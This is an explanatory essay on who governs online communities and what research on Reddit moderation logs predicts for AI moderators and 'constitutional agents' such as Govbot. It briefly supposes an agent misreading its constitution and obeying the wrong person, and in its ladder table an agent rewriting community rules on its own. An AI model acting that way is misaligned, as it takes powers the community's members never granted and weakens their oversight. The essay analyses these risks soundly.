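# What Research on Online Moderation Predicts for AI Agents That Govern Communities

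## Who governs online communities, and what it means for an AI agent to do so

An online community is a group of people who meet on a shared website or chat service, usually around a common interest. Communities of any size develop rules, and on most platforms volunteers apply them. A moderator is a person or program with the power to remove posts or restrict members. Wikipedia calls the comparable role an administrator. Governing a community also includes writing and interpreting the rules, deciding appeals (requests from the affected person to review a decision), and appointing or dismissing others who hold these powers.

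Programs have helped govern online communities for years by removing posts that match a pattern. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can judge whether a post breaks a rule written in ordinary English. Platforms have begun to use them for this, and one proposal would put a model in charge of all of a community's governance. The effects would depend on who holds the governing powers today.

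### Reddit, Discord and Wikipedia

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, or subreddits. Whoever founds a subreddit becomes its first moderator and picks the others. Moderators write and enforce the subreddit's rules. They take most community moderation actions without the company's involvement, according to Reddit's 2024 filing under a California disclosure law. They have no technical means to edit another member's post, read private messages or delete the subreddit, according to MakeUseOf.

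Reddit can overrule its moderators. Its staff enforce a sitewide content policy and can ban whole communities. Under the user agreement, the company can also dismiss a moderator "for any reason or no reason" and overturn any moderator's decision. In July 2023, during protests over new charges for outside software, Reddit dismissed the moderators of several large subreddits and put a company account in charge, as Tech Newsday reported in *Reddit takes control of large subreddits in crackdown on API protests* (2023). Members have much less power. Their votes rank posts but do not choose moderators, although the filing calls the system "akin to a democracy". Only staff can remove a subreddit's top moderator, according to a Reddit employee's message described in The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears about rules*.

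A Discord community is called a "server", although it runs on Discord's computers. Its creator owns it and grants powers through roles. Each role is a set of permissions with a rank, and the rank matters as much as the permissions. In *Role Permissions/Priority for Moderators*, a user of Discord's support forum explained that when a moderator leaves and comes back, the other moderators cannot restore the role because it ranks equal to their own, so they have to wait for the owner to do it. In *Permission elevated due to higher role*, another user had created a role only to change the colour of one moderator's name. Because the new role ranked higher, that moderator could now remove the other moderators' roles. Only Discord has authority over the owner, and it can close a server that breaks its terms.

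Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own community and its own administrators. The English edition has about 800. They can delete pages, lock them against editing and block users, and they must give a reason for each block, which the software logs permanently. Candidates for administrator usually have a long record of work on the encyclopedia, and other editors vote on them. Candidates normally succeed with more than 75 percent support and fail with less than 65 percent. For results in between, higher-ranking editors called bureaucrats decide whether there is a consensus. Editors also write the site's policies. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the servers, can ban users itself but leaves ordinary decisions to the volunteers. According to Nathan Schneider's *Governable Spaces* (2024), the co-founder Jimmy Wales still has special authority on the English edition for when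 the other structures fail, though it has shrunk after several cases of overreach.

### Implicit feudalism

Unlike Wikipedia, most online communities have what Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls implicit feudalism, in which the founder and the founder's appointees hold nearly absolute power and ordinary members have no means of transferring it to anyone else. It is implicit because it comes with the software and no platform advertises it. When Schneider started an email list that grew past 500 people, the program put him in charge by default, as New_ Public recounts in *The internet was supposed to be democratic. Why isn’t it?* His short essay *Implicit Feudalism* (University of Colorado, 2021) compares such groups unfavourably with his mother's garden club, whose members turn to eight pages of bylaws when they have a conflict.

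The pattern has a technical origin. In the late 1970s hobbyists began to run bulletin-board systems, early forums that users reached by telephone line, on their home computers. The host could switch off the machine and might face legal consequences for what guests posted, so it made some sense for the host to decide everything. Later mailing-list and chat software gave administrators the same kind of control. Communities on Reddit or Facebook don't run on their founders' computers, so the technical reason no longer applies. Schneider gives an economic explanation for why the power remained. America Online had compensated its volunteer moderators with cheaper access and drew scrutiny from the US Department of Labor. Later platforms avoided such payments and rewarded moderators with unchecked power instead.

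Members can leave a community, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. He contrasted it with voice, the capacity to change an organization from within. Online communities have plenty of voice in the form of complaints, but they lack what Schneider and his co-author Seth Frey call effective voice, meaning speech that has "a binding effect according to transparent processes", such as a vote that removes a moderator. Exit is often harder than it looks, because the people a member came for stay behind.

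It is debatable how much of this the software causes. The sociologist Robert Michels predicted in 1911 that human societies drift toward rule by a few, and empirical studies of online communities mostly find the same. Schneider replies that the tools never allowed communities to try the alternative. Debian, a volunteer-built operating system whose developers elect their leader, supports his view. So does the programming language Python, whose developers set up an elected council of five after its founder resigned in 2018. But Wikipedia has the elections that other sites lack, and by Schneider's own account its government has grown less inclusive over time, so software defaults cannot be the only cause. He also sets aside whether democratic communities work better, which makes implicit feudalism stronger as a description of who holds power than as an argument that somebody else should hold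 it.

### Why Schneider came to propose constitutional agents

For years, Schneider's remedy was to add conventional software, in a design he and his collaborators called modular politics. Members would add a referendum or a randomly chosen panel to their community's platform and connect it to the moderators' powers. He thought this would work only if the base of the system was deterministic.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, a February 2026 post, Schneider distinguishes deterministic from nondeterministic mechanisms. A deterministic mechanism follows strict instructions and always gives the same output for the same input, as when 51 percent of the vote wins a majority-rule election. A nondeterministic mechanism, such as a court, involves judgment, and its result may surprise people. Working governments mix the two, and so does a typical subreddit. Its moderators use judgment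 to decide on a policy. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule bot, then acts deterministically on every post that matches a pattern the moderators have set. If a quarrel follows, the moderators use judgment again to mediate. Members can rely on the deterministic parts to follow the rules, while the nondeterministic parts can take account of context. Schneider wanted a deterministic base so that power would not drift to whoever had the skills to run the server.

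Modular politics did not catch on. It was hard to build, people exploited clear rules in ways that violated their spirit, and complicated systems favoured the technically skilled. Two developments then moved Schneider, "quite reluctantly", toward the opposite design. The AI company Anthropic had chosen to govern its chatbot Claude mainly through an essay of nearly 30,000 words in plain English. Users of the agent program OpenClaw were also letting it run their computers on plain-language instructions, which caused some mayhem but also produced real results. If a model can follow an essay and operate software, a community could write its constitution in ordinary language and have an agent, called a constitutional agent, carry it out with the tools the platform already offers. The constitution might set a voting threshold for amendments, describe the community's values, or leave all authority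 with one person. Schneider would allow rigid checks around the agent, such as a supermajority vote that overrides it, and a platform could impose a "meta-constitution" that limits what each community may adopt.

Schneider's *Govbot* (2026) is an early prototype that works on Mastodon, a network of independently run social-media servers. A language model reads the community's constitution, tracks proposals and disputes, decides what the constitution requires and carries out the administrative action, recording its reasoning and a citation. Fixed code handles arithmetic, dates and random selection, but the model works out who has authority. Schneider's change note, *Switch to LLM-driven agent with zero hard-coded governance logic*, records the removal of all built-in checks for specific users and roles. The same program can therefore serve a dictatorship or a cooperative, but it can also misread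 the constitution and obey the wrong person, a mistake that ordinary permission settings are meant to prevent.

Schneider had long been sceptical of agents in government, for two reasons that still apply. Research by his group Metagov suggests that agents mostly shift human effort from running the community to managing the bot, and models carry biases from their training. He thinks a well-crafted constitution could compensate for the biases, but so far this is only a hope. A third difficulty follows from his own diagnosis, because somebody has to install and operate the agent. Govbot's setup instructions have this operator enter the server's access credentials, choose the model and tell the program where to find the constitution. The operator can also replace that file or stop the program, much as the host of a bulletin board could shut it down. A constitutional agent takes daily decisions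 away from the founder but doesn't remove the power that comes with technical access, so the old problem remains unless members also have some hold over the operator.

*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a parallel idea from Audrey Tang and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green, the "Kami", a small AI that serves a defined community and answers to it. The article also calls for users to be able to take their accumulated context with them when they switch providers, which would make exit easier.

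### A ladder of delegation

Several levels of power lie between a keyword filter and a constitutional agent. Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge posts against a rule's intent, already offers two of them. Moderators choose whether it flags a suspect post or removes it, as Horne explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). The table lists the levels from least to most power.

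| What the software does | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Applies fixed patterns | AutoModerator removes every post that contains a listed phrase | The patterns, and every case they miss |
| Interprets a rule and flags | Rules Hub judges that a sarcastic comment is an insult and sends it to the moderators' queue | Whether to remove the comment |
| Interprets a rule and removes | Rules Hub, on another setting, removes the same comment at once | The rule, and whether to restore the comment |
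| Sanctions members | Govbot suspends an account because the constitution calls for it | The constitution, and any appeal |
| Decides appeals | Govbot hears the suspended member's case under the constitution's dispute process | The constitution, and any override |
| Changes the rules | An agent rewrites a rule that keeps causing disputes and puts the new text into force | Whatever veto the constitution leaves them |

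The Govbot examples show what its design permits. The last row is hypothetical, because in Schneider's sketch members would normally amend the constitution themselves. Every system from flagging upward is an AI moderator, meaning a system built on a language model that interprets rules and acts on posts or members, with or without human approval. Some steps are larger than others. When software moves from flagging to removing, a person may never look at the case unless somebody complains. When it also decides appeals, the complaint can go back to the model that made the decision.

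### How an agent differs from a volunteer

Most of the evidence about community government concerns human moderators and rule bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Reddit cases that moderators had disputed, but even those cases came from decisions made by people and existing automation. Predictions for an AI agent are therefore inferences, and some are much stronger than others. A finding about how members respond when a post disappears without explanation has a good chance of applying to communities run by an AI agent, since the members are still human. A finding that depends on what moderators want, or on what they fear from their neighbours, is a poor guide because the agent has no such wants and no neighbours.

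The most obvious difference is that an agent can read every post as it arrives, while a volunteer reads some of them in spare hours. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk on AI ethics, forecasts AI a thousand or even ten thousand times faster than people, but a far smaller gap would be enough for an agent enforcing a badly worded rule to remove hundreds of posts before any moderator opened the log. Enforcing a rule every time also makes it stricter in practice, because members are used to volunteers enforcing it only now and then.

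One model can also act in many communities at once. Suppose the moderators of 1,000 communities each have an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of joke. About 50 communities will get it wrong, and a member treated unfairly in one can move to another. If all 1,000 use a single model with the same 5 percent chance of error, the average is still 50, but either every community misjudges the joke or none does. Real communities would give the model different rules, so their errors would overlap only in part. Still, leaving a community helps a member less when the same model moderates the others. Reddit has accepted a version of this argument for human moderators. *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* reported that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that "distinct communities require distinct leaders" when he announced limits on how many popular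 subreddits one person may moderate.

An agent is not a member of the community, so it has no record to be judged on when it starts and no reputation to lose if it treats people badly. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, judge a candidate for administrator on years of visible work, and a volunteer moderator who treats people badly has to keep dealing with them. An agent may also have no friends to favour, which could make it fairer in a quarrel between an old member and a newcomer, though the model itself may still be biased.

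An AI agent also does not tire, so studies that trace bad decisions to overwork or burnout mostly do not apply to it, although the people who supervise it can still burn out. If platforms give volunteer moderators unchecked power because they do not pay them, that excuse does not apply to an agent, which needs no reward. Volunteers can also put pressure on a platform by stopping work in protest, which an agent under the platform's control presumably will not do.

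Finally, a vendor can change an AI agent's judgment by updating its model, which it cannot do to a volunteer. On Reddit, the vendor may increasingly be the platform. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) predicts that all trusted automation there will eventually run within the company's own ecosystem. Reddit can already overturn a moderator's decisions one at a time. If it controlled the model, it could change thousands of future decisions with a single update, without changing any subreddit's written rules.

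## What moderators do, and how much of it software already does

Most members notice a moderator's work only when something disappears. A removed comment leaves the word "[removed]", but Reddit notifies only the person banned about a ban, and members cannot tell when a moderator has read a reported post and decided to leave it up. Researchers long saw much the same, because they collected what Reddit shows in public. The rest is in the moderation log, which records every action anyone takes with a subreddit's moderator powers. Only that subreddit's moderators can read the log, and nobody can edit it.

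Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained these logs for 126 subreddits. Eighty-four already published theirs through a bot. These communities tended to cover niche subjects, such as cryptocurrency and adult material, and to strongly oppose censorship, and none was large. To balance the sample, the researchers asked the moderators of 400 randomly chosen subreddits to share their logs. Forty-two teams agreed, including those of three subreddits with more than a million subscribers. The sample consists of volunteers, but its average moderator was close to the Reddit average on public measures such as account age.

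The logs contain more than three million actions of 64 types by 967 moderator accounts. The researchers classed 39 of these accounts as bots because of their names, because they took more than 3,000 actions in a day, or because moderators had identified them as bots. The logs date from about 2020 and 2021, before moderators had language models, so the logs provide a baseline for what older software could do.

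### Who does which work

Across all 126 subreddits, the logs recorded 25,812 actions a day, 73 percent of them by bots. The table shows Li and colleagues' daily totals for the main types of action, and the bots' share calculated from those totals. The last column is based on their rating of how much effort a non-moderator would need to discover that the action had happened.

| Action | People, per day | Bots, per day | Bots' share | Can members see it? |
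|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin a post or comment to the top | 235 | 5,256 | 96% | Easily |
| Mark a comment as official | 450 | 3,615 | 89% | Easily |
| Lock a thread against replies | 137 | 498 | 78% | Easily |
| Remove a post | 821 | 2,714 | 77% | With some searching |
| Remove a comment | 1,477 | 4,508 | 75% | Easily |
| Change a post's label | 796 | 271 | 25% | With some searching |
| Approve a post | 1,159 | 175 | 13% | Practically never |
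| Ban or unban a member | 220 | 20 | 8% | Practically never |
| Approve a comment | 1,017 | 43 | 4% | Practically never |
| Set a post's reports aside | 334 | 6 | 2% | Practically never |
| Edit a rule | 3 | 0 | 0% | With some searching |

Bots made about three quarters of the removals and posted nearly all the pinned notices. People made about nine in ten of the approvals and bans. An approval is a decision to let a post stay up, typically after a member has reported it or a program has held it back. Human moderators approved nearly as many posts and comments a day (2,176) as they removed (2,298).

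Members see little of this human work. In the median subreddit, 43 percent of human moderators' actions were practically impossible for an outsider to detect, and only 23 percent were easy to see. For bots, the figures were 2 percent and 62 percent. Anyone who judges moderation by what is publicly visible will therefore miss most of what human moderators do and mistake much of the bots' work for theirs.

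The mix of human moderation actions also varied widely between communities. Removals made up 2 percent of human actions in one subreddit and 94 percent in another, while approvals made up 92 percent in a third. A product that automates removal well would therefore change moderation a lot in some of these communities and very little in others.

The 73 percent figure counts log entries, so the bots' share of decisions was probably well below that, and their share of the effort lower still. A bot that removes a post, writes a comment to explain why, marks the comment as official and pins it adds several entries for one decision, while a person who bans a member after a long argument adds only one. The log also omits some of the most laborious work, including replies to members' private messages and discussions within the moderation team. The busiest communities dominate the total, since the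 largest had more than 20,000 comments a day and the median a little over 100.

### How AutoModerator acts on a post

AutoModerator follows instructions that moderators keep on a page of their subreddit's wiki. Each instruction pairs a condition with an action. In a bicycle repair subreddit that forbids sales, the condition might be that a post contains the words "for sale". AutoModerator checks each post as soon as a member submits it. If the post contains those words, AutoModerator can remove it. It can also flag the post, which leaves it up and puts it on a list for the moderators, or filter it, which hides it until a moderator decides.

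The list, called the moderation queue, also includes posts that members have reported and posts that Reddit's own spam detection has caught. A moderator opens each item and approves or removes it.

The software matches text literally, so the instruction above would catch a member who asks whether an old part is still for sale anywhere and miss one who writes that a frame "needs a new home, $200". The moderator adds a phrase or an exception after each such mistake. Longer instructions use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that few volunteers can read. Horne remarks that the person who wrote a subreddit's instructions may have left years ago. Testing instructions was awkward enough that researchers built a separate tool, ModSandbox, where moderators could try them out safely.

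Conditions can also apply to the author. Many subreddits turn away accounts that are too new or have too little karma, a score based on other users' votes. These thresholds stop a lot of spam, but they also stop genuine newcomers, who often don't know the thresholds exist.

Some moderators accept such mistakes on purpose. In earlier research by Jhaver and colleagues, moderators described setting their tools to catch as much as possible, even if that meant catching harmless posts. Li and colleagues found an extreme case, a subreddit where AutoModerator made 0.9 removals for every comment submitted, and human moderators then went through the removed comments and approved the acceptable ones. The moderators were still reading the comments, even though the log looks like heavy automation.

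Moderators often need more context than a glance at the queue gives them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together moderate more than 400 subreddits. Most regularly left the queue in the middle of a review to check the surrounding conversation, the member's history or what other moderators had already done about the post, even though Reddit had added panels to the queue that show some of this context. Some cleared the queue every day like a checklist, while others used it to look for patterns across the community or dealt with members' reports first. Respondents also described failures to coordinate when several moderators worked through the same queue.

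The survey relies on moderators' own accounts and does not measure how long these tasks take, but it suggests why people still handled approvals. Pattern matching can detect an insult in a comment, but someone has to find out whether the two members have been teasing each other for years. A language model could make that judgment if it had their earlier conversations to read, but not from the comment alone.

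### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit began adding language tools to other parts of this system before it changed enforcement. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company introduced AI-suggested removal reasons for moderators in March 2026. It also extended Post Guidance, which warns members before they publish something that breaks a rule, to check links in drafts. Stuff (2026) reported that further prompts about labels and first comments followed in August. Warning members before they post can prevent removals, because they can correct the post before a moderator sees it.

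Rules Hub, which Reddit announced on 5 August 2026, goes further and enforces the rules. Moderators choose which of their written rules the language model should apply automatically. It can flag, filter or remove a post, the same three options AutoModerator offers. Before switching a rule on, moderators can run it against older posts to see what it would have caught. Afterwards, they can see a log of why the system acted and figures on how each rule is performing.

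In the bicycle subreddit, such a model should classify the frame that needs a new home as a sale and not pick out the question about the old part. It will make other mistakes, and the action the moderators choose determines who has to deal with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a community gets 1,000 comments a day, of which 20 break a rule, and that the model catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly picks out 2 percent of the rest. It will act on about 38 comments, slightly more than half of them harmless. If it sends them to the queue, the moderators have to read all 38. If it filters them, the moderators have to read the same number, and the harmless comments stay hidden until they finish. If it removes them, the moderators don't have to read any, but about 20 harmless comments a day stay removed unless the people who wrote them complain or somebody checks the log.

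Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, also worries that false positives may increase as moderators assess fewer posts themselves, but takes some comfort from Reddit's promise of a high level of human oversight. On the removal setting, though, that oversight depends on volunteers choosing to read a log, and the setting lets them skip that kind of work.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, including some members of the moderator council that the company consults. The size of the trial shows that many moderators were willing to try the system, but not how accurate it was. Judging accuracy would require knowing how often moderators reversed the model's decisions and how many violations it missed.

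In August Reddit made Rules Hub available to all new subreddits and expected a wider release later in 2026. It said the system was not ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web, Reddit also promised to leave current enforcement set-ups alone until moderators had helped test the replacements. New subreddits are the easiest place to begin because they have few posts and no old instructions to convert. The default also matters most there, because a founder who starts with Rules Hub may never learn to use AutoModerator.

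Experienced moderators were less impressed. In *Reddit mods*, Ray and Scott quote one who wrote in Reddit's forum for moderation announcements that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of the subreddit's 8 rules. Another asked the company to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that moving communities over to it was still the goal. The moderator's count covers only one subreddit, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the site. The concession is stronger evidence because it came from the company that wants the change.

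A plausible reason for the gap is that many rules depend on facts that are not in the post. A model cannot tell from a picture's title whether somebody else posted the picture last week, whether the author has reached a daily posting limit, or whether the subreddit allows jokes on that day of the week. A program can check the last two with a counter and a calendar, without interpreting any text.

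Limits on new accounts are the clearest case. Reddit says it wants communities to "rely less on things like karma and account age", and Hutchinson reports that the company expects better detection of misuse to make this possible. Ray and Scott object that the limits that frustrate newcomers also stop banned members who open new accounts. Reading posts for intent will not distinguish the two groups, because a banned member's first post may be polite. Reddit may be able to distinguish them using account information that moderators never see. If it does, the platform will make a decision that each community used to make with its own crude threshold.

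### What an AI moderator takes over first

The evidence suggests that AI moderators will first take over removing posts and sending the notices that explain removals, because human moderators have already handed most of that work to bots and are used to correcting the results. Approving reported posts will come next, then banning members, and finally writing rules and answering members who object. Rules Hub fits this order so far. Each of its three actions holds a post back or draws attention to it, and none of them approves a reported post or bans anyone.

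The weak point in this prediction is that the logs record what bots did but not why they did so little of the other work. Moderators may have kept approvals for themselves because pattern-matching rules can't weigh context. Language models are much better at that, so if this is the reason, software could quickly take on approvals as well as removals. Moderators may instead want a person to make the final decision, in which case a better model would change little. The survey of the moderation queue gives some support to the first explanation, since moderators were mostly looking for information. Bans seem different because a wrong ban harms a member far more than a wrong removal does, even though AutoModerator's successors could presumably recognise a repeat offender.

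Removals made up a third of human moderators' actions in Li and colleagues' logs, so an AI moderator that took over every removal would leave two thirds of the logged human actions in place. If it also took over approvals, about 36 percent would remain, or some 2,500 actions a day across the 126 subreddits, mostly labels, notices, reports and bans. Moderators would also still have the private messages and team discussions that the logs omit, and removals that members think are mistaken would probably add to the messages.

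Rules Hub would not fully replace the older bots either. Removals were 38 percent of the bots' actions, while 56 percent were pinning, marking and similar work in comment threads. Some of this work consists only of notices explaining removals, and would move with them. The rest has little to do with enforcement, and Reddit says AutoModerator's other functions will stay.

The opposing view is that language models remove the burden of upkeep. The Next Web predicts that plain-language rules will reduce the work of writing regular expressions and maintaining keyword lists, which is surely right, if incomplete. A single sentence about sales can replace a long list of phrases, and any moderator can read it. That would help a team whose only technical member has left, and it could also spread the work more evenly. In the log study's 36 subreddits with ten or more human moderators, a few people did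 most of the moderating, and in one large news subreddit a single moderator did 72 percent of it.

But writing patterns was a small part of the logged work. Changes to AutoModerator's instructions count as wiki revisions, and people made only 95 wiki revisions of any kind a day, less than 1.5 percent of their actions. One such revision may take an evening, so the count understates the effort. Even so, the 2,176 daily approvals seem to have taken more time, and an unknown share of them corrected bots' mistakes. A language model will save moderators some time by sparing them the pattern notation, but it will save them more if it makes fewer false matches than the patterns did.

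The Metagov research that made Schneider sceptical of agents suggests that automation creates new tasks, and so does *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024). This review, which includes Reddit's moderators among its examples, says that machines in cooperative settings raise efficiency by handling large volumes of tasks but lower it by introducing new types of work. It draws on selected examples and does not say which effect is larger.

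In the logs, larger subreddits were more likely to use bots for both removals and notices, yet their human moderators took about as many actions per post as those of small subreddits. If bots simply replaced human work, we would expect moderators in the larger subreddits to take fewer actions per post. The comparison shows no sign that bots reduced human work, but it is weak evidence because large communities might have needed far more human work without them.

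Rules Hub will likely give moderators new work, including choosing rules, testing them on old posts, reading the logs and rewording rules that the model misapplies. Communities that switch gradually will also have to maintain AutoModerator in the meantime. Moderators can skip nearly all of this work, and many probably will, since they are volunteers and the system runs without it. They would then spend fewer hours moderating, but some members would have posts wrongly removed as a result.

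Language models will probably eliminate most pattern-writing but still need supervision. Logs from before and after a community adopts Rules Hub could test this. If the upkeep disappears, approvals should fall along with human removals, and rule edits should return to their old rate of about one per subreddit every six weeks after the initial adjustments. If the work has only shifted to other tasks, human removals will fall while rule edits, reversals and complaints from members rise.

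## Disputed cases and errors

The moderation log records both decisions when one moderator overrules another, so researchers can find the cases on which a community's moderators disagreed. Alipour and colleagues call these cases the gray area. A case is disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same post or comment. Typically, AutoModerator removes a comment because it contains a listed word, and a moderator then reads and approves it. Occasionally, another moderator removes it again.

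The researchers collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits and kept the approvals and removals, about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments. They treated 67 accounts as bots because of their names, and these bots took 44 percent of the actions. The other 783 moderators were people. The researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, in case language models had changed how moderators worked.

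All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most of them, including r/socialism and r/conspiracy, discuss politics or other controversial subjects. Their moderators probably see more borderline comments than moderators of a knitting forum do, and a team that publishes its log may also be more willing to reverse its decisions. The dispute rates may well be lower in other communities.

### How often moderators overrule each other

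About one action in seven (13.5 percent) belonged to a disputed case. Alipour and colleagues also describe this as one case in seven, but that is too high if they counted actions. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions can cover at most about 289,000 comments, or 8 percent of the total.

The bots' role in these disputes is harder to determine because the study gives two figures with different denominators. Cases involving at least one bot account for 46 percent of disputed actions, and cases with only human moderators account for the other 54 percent. When disputes are instead counted as sequences, sorted by who acted first and who acted last, 87 percent began with a bot and ended with a person, and only 8 percent began with one person and ended with another.

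The two figures are hard to reconcile. If both described the same set of cases, a dispute among people would need about 14 times as many actions as a dispute with a bot, or some 28 actions on an average comment, which isn't credible. The researchers may have counted sequences in a narrower set of cases, but they don't explain the difference. They compare the 87 percent with the bots' 44 percent share of all actions and conclude that bots cause far more than their share of disputes. The 46 percent figure wouldn't support that conclusion.

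The direction of the disagreements is much clearer. In 93 percent of the disputes that went from a bot to a person, the bot removed the comment and the person then approved it. Bots that acted first in a dispute removed the comment 95 percent of the time, while people who acted first approved it 69 percent of the time.

The 95 percent figure can't be used as an error rate for bots, because a case becomes disputed only if somebody reviews it, and nobody reviews most of what bots remove. Some reversals are also planned. At least one of the subreddits had a bot filter every comment by default, and each comment its moderators later approved would count as a dispute. Moderators also sometimes remove a whole thread and restore it later. Nearly 40 percent of the comments were in the log only because somebody had put the entire conversation under review.

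Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by human moderators and found that the moderator who reversed a decision had, on average, been on the team 51 days longer than the one who made it. They interpreted this as experts correcting beginners. But 51 days is a small difference in communities where some moderators joined ten years before others. Seniority also brings authority as well as skill, so a newer moderator may see a mistake but hesitate to overrule a more senior colleague.

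### What they disagree about

About 594,000 of the comments had a usable reason in the logs. Trolling, or posting to provoke, made up almost 10 percent of the disputed cases and 5 percent of the undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading, in which members of one subreddit join in disrupting another, were also more common among the disputed cases. Comments about suicide made up 1.5 percent of the disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disagreed about spam, links or formatting.

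Anyone can count a comment's length, but whether its author is trolling depends on intent.

Many of the other disputes arose because a filter matched a word or string of letters without regard to context. AutoModerator removed a comment by someone who jokingly called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. In another subreddit, a filter meant to block discussion of transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". Human moderators reversed both kinds of mistake. In political subreddits, filters for "idiot" removed comments such as one whose author was "scrolling comments like an idiot", but moderators rarely restored them. A false match counts as a dispute only if moderators reverse it, so a low dispute rate can mean either that the filter is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

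A language model should avoid most of these false matches, which is probably the largest improvement an AI moderator would bring to disputed cases. It would help much less with the disputes about intent, where human moderators read the same comment and still disagreed.

### Language models on the same cases

Alipour and colleagues tested six models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half the cases were disputed, and each half was split evenly between cases that ended in approval and cases that ended in removal. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the correct answer.

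The researchers scored the models by macro-F1. For approvals and removals separately, this measure combines the share of actual cases a model identifies with the share of its picks that are correct, then averages the two results. A perfect score is 1. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and a model that gives the same answer nearly every time scores lower.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot |
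|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

No model did meaningfully better than chance on disputes among people. The models did almost as well on disputes with a bot as on undisputed human decisions, which is consistent with the idea that many disputes with bots come from crude filters.

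Surprisingly, the best model scored only 0.61 in the first column, even though nobody had disputed those decisions. Models of very different sizes scored almost the same, so something other than ability probably limited their scores. One possible cause is missing context, since the models saw only the comment and not the rest of the conversation. Another is the labels used to score the models. If a moderator removed a whole thread, the harmless comments in it count as correct removals. Alipour and colleagues set such comments aside when they studied moderators' reasons, but they don't report doing so for this test.

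For most cases in the last column, the "correct" answer is presumably a bot's decision that no person contradicted. Some bots also act on the age of an account, information the models did not have. A model's answer may well be right when it differs from such a bot's decision.

To test whether disputed comments are inherently harder to judge, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the data and measured how much each comment's text helped it predict the outcome. This measure, pointwise V-information, is log₂ p(outcome given the text) − log₂ p(outcome without the text). Suppose half of all cases end in removal. If the text of a removed comment raises the classifier's estimate of removal to 80 percent, the comment scores about 0.7. If the text lowers the estimate to 20 percent, the comment scores about −1.3, meaning the text was misleading. One removed comment with a score of −2.4 contains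 nothing that explains its removal. It reads "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during a quiet moment at work.

Disputes among people scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions, while disputes with a bot scored higher. Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes among people are intrinsically difficult and that better models may not be enough. The measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it depends by definition on the classifier, here an older and much smaller language model called RoBERTa. A comment that was hard for RoBERTa to classify might be easy for a system that recognises the joke in it. Still, an AI moderator would probably gain more from access to the thread and the member's history than from a newer model.

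The study appeared in January 2026, so it includes none of the models released since. The researchers published their code but withheld the data for ethical reasons, so others cannot easily test newer models on the same cases. The scores come from mostly small models given very little context, and they are a poor guide to the error rate of an AI moderator installed today.

### What members would have decided

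It is also strange to treat a moderator's last action as the correct answer when members of the community may disagree with it. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared members' judgments with those of an AI system and of paid moderators on the news site AOL, where the company OpenWeb runs the discussions. In a survey, 863 registered users read ten real comments containing violence, hate speech, sexual material, personal attacks or private information, and decided whether each should stay on the site. They made 8,588 decisions and chose to leave the comment up in 66 percent of them. The AI had published seven of the ten comments and held three, while the paid moderators approved five and blocked five.

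OpenWeb's AI and the professionals were making different decisions, so this comparison doesn't show that the AI was more lenient. The AI decides only whether others can read one of these comments while it awaits a professional's review. The professional makes the final decision to approve or block it. A professional who approves a comment the AI held is not really disagreeing with the AI, because the AI held the comment for that review.

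With that caution, users matched the AI in 65 percent of their decisions and the professionals in 54 percent. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. If one party published 66 percent of comments at random and another published 70 percent, they would agree 56 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no agreement beyond chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. It was very low in both comparisons, at 0.19 between users and the AI and 0.09 between users and the professionals.

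Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI and 118 with the professionals, but the comparison depends entirely on the four comments that the AI and the professionals treated differently. On one of them, in the private-information category, 78 percent of users would have published the comment, as the AI did, and that comment alone produces just over half of the gap. Barnoy's margin of error is narrow because the survey included many users, but it doesn't account for the small number of comments. A different set of ten comments could easily have put users closer to the professionals. The result is also limited because OpenWeb ran the survey and showed users the comments without the surrounding conversation.

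In 35 percent of their decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not bad enough to remove. An AI moderator could identify every insult correctly and still remove far more than these users want, because it also has to judge how bad an insult must be to justify removal.

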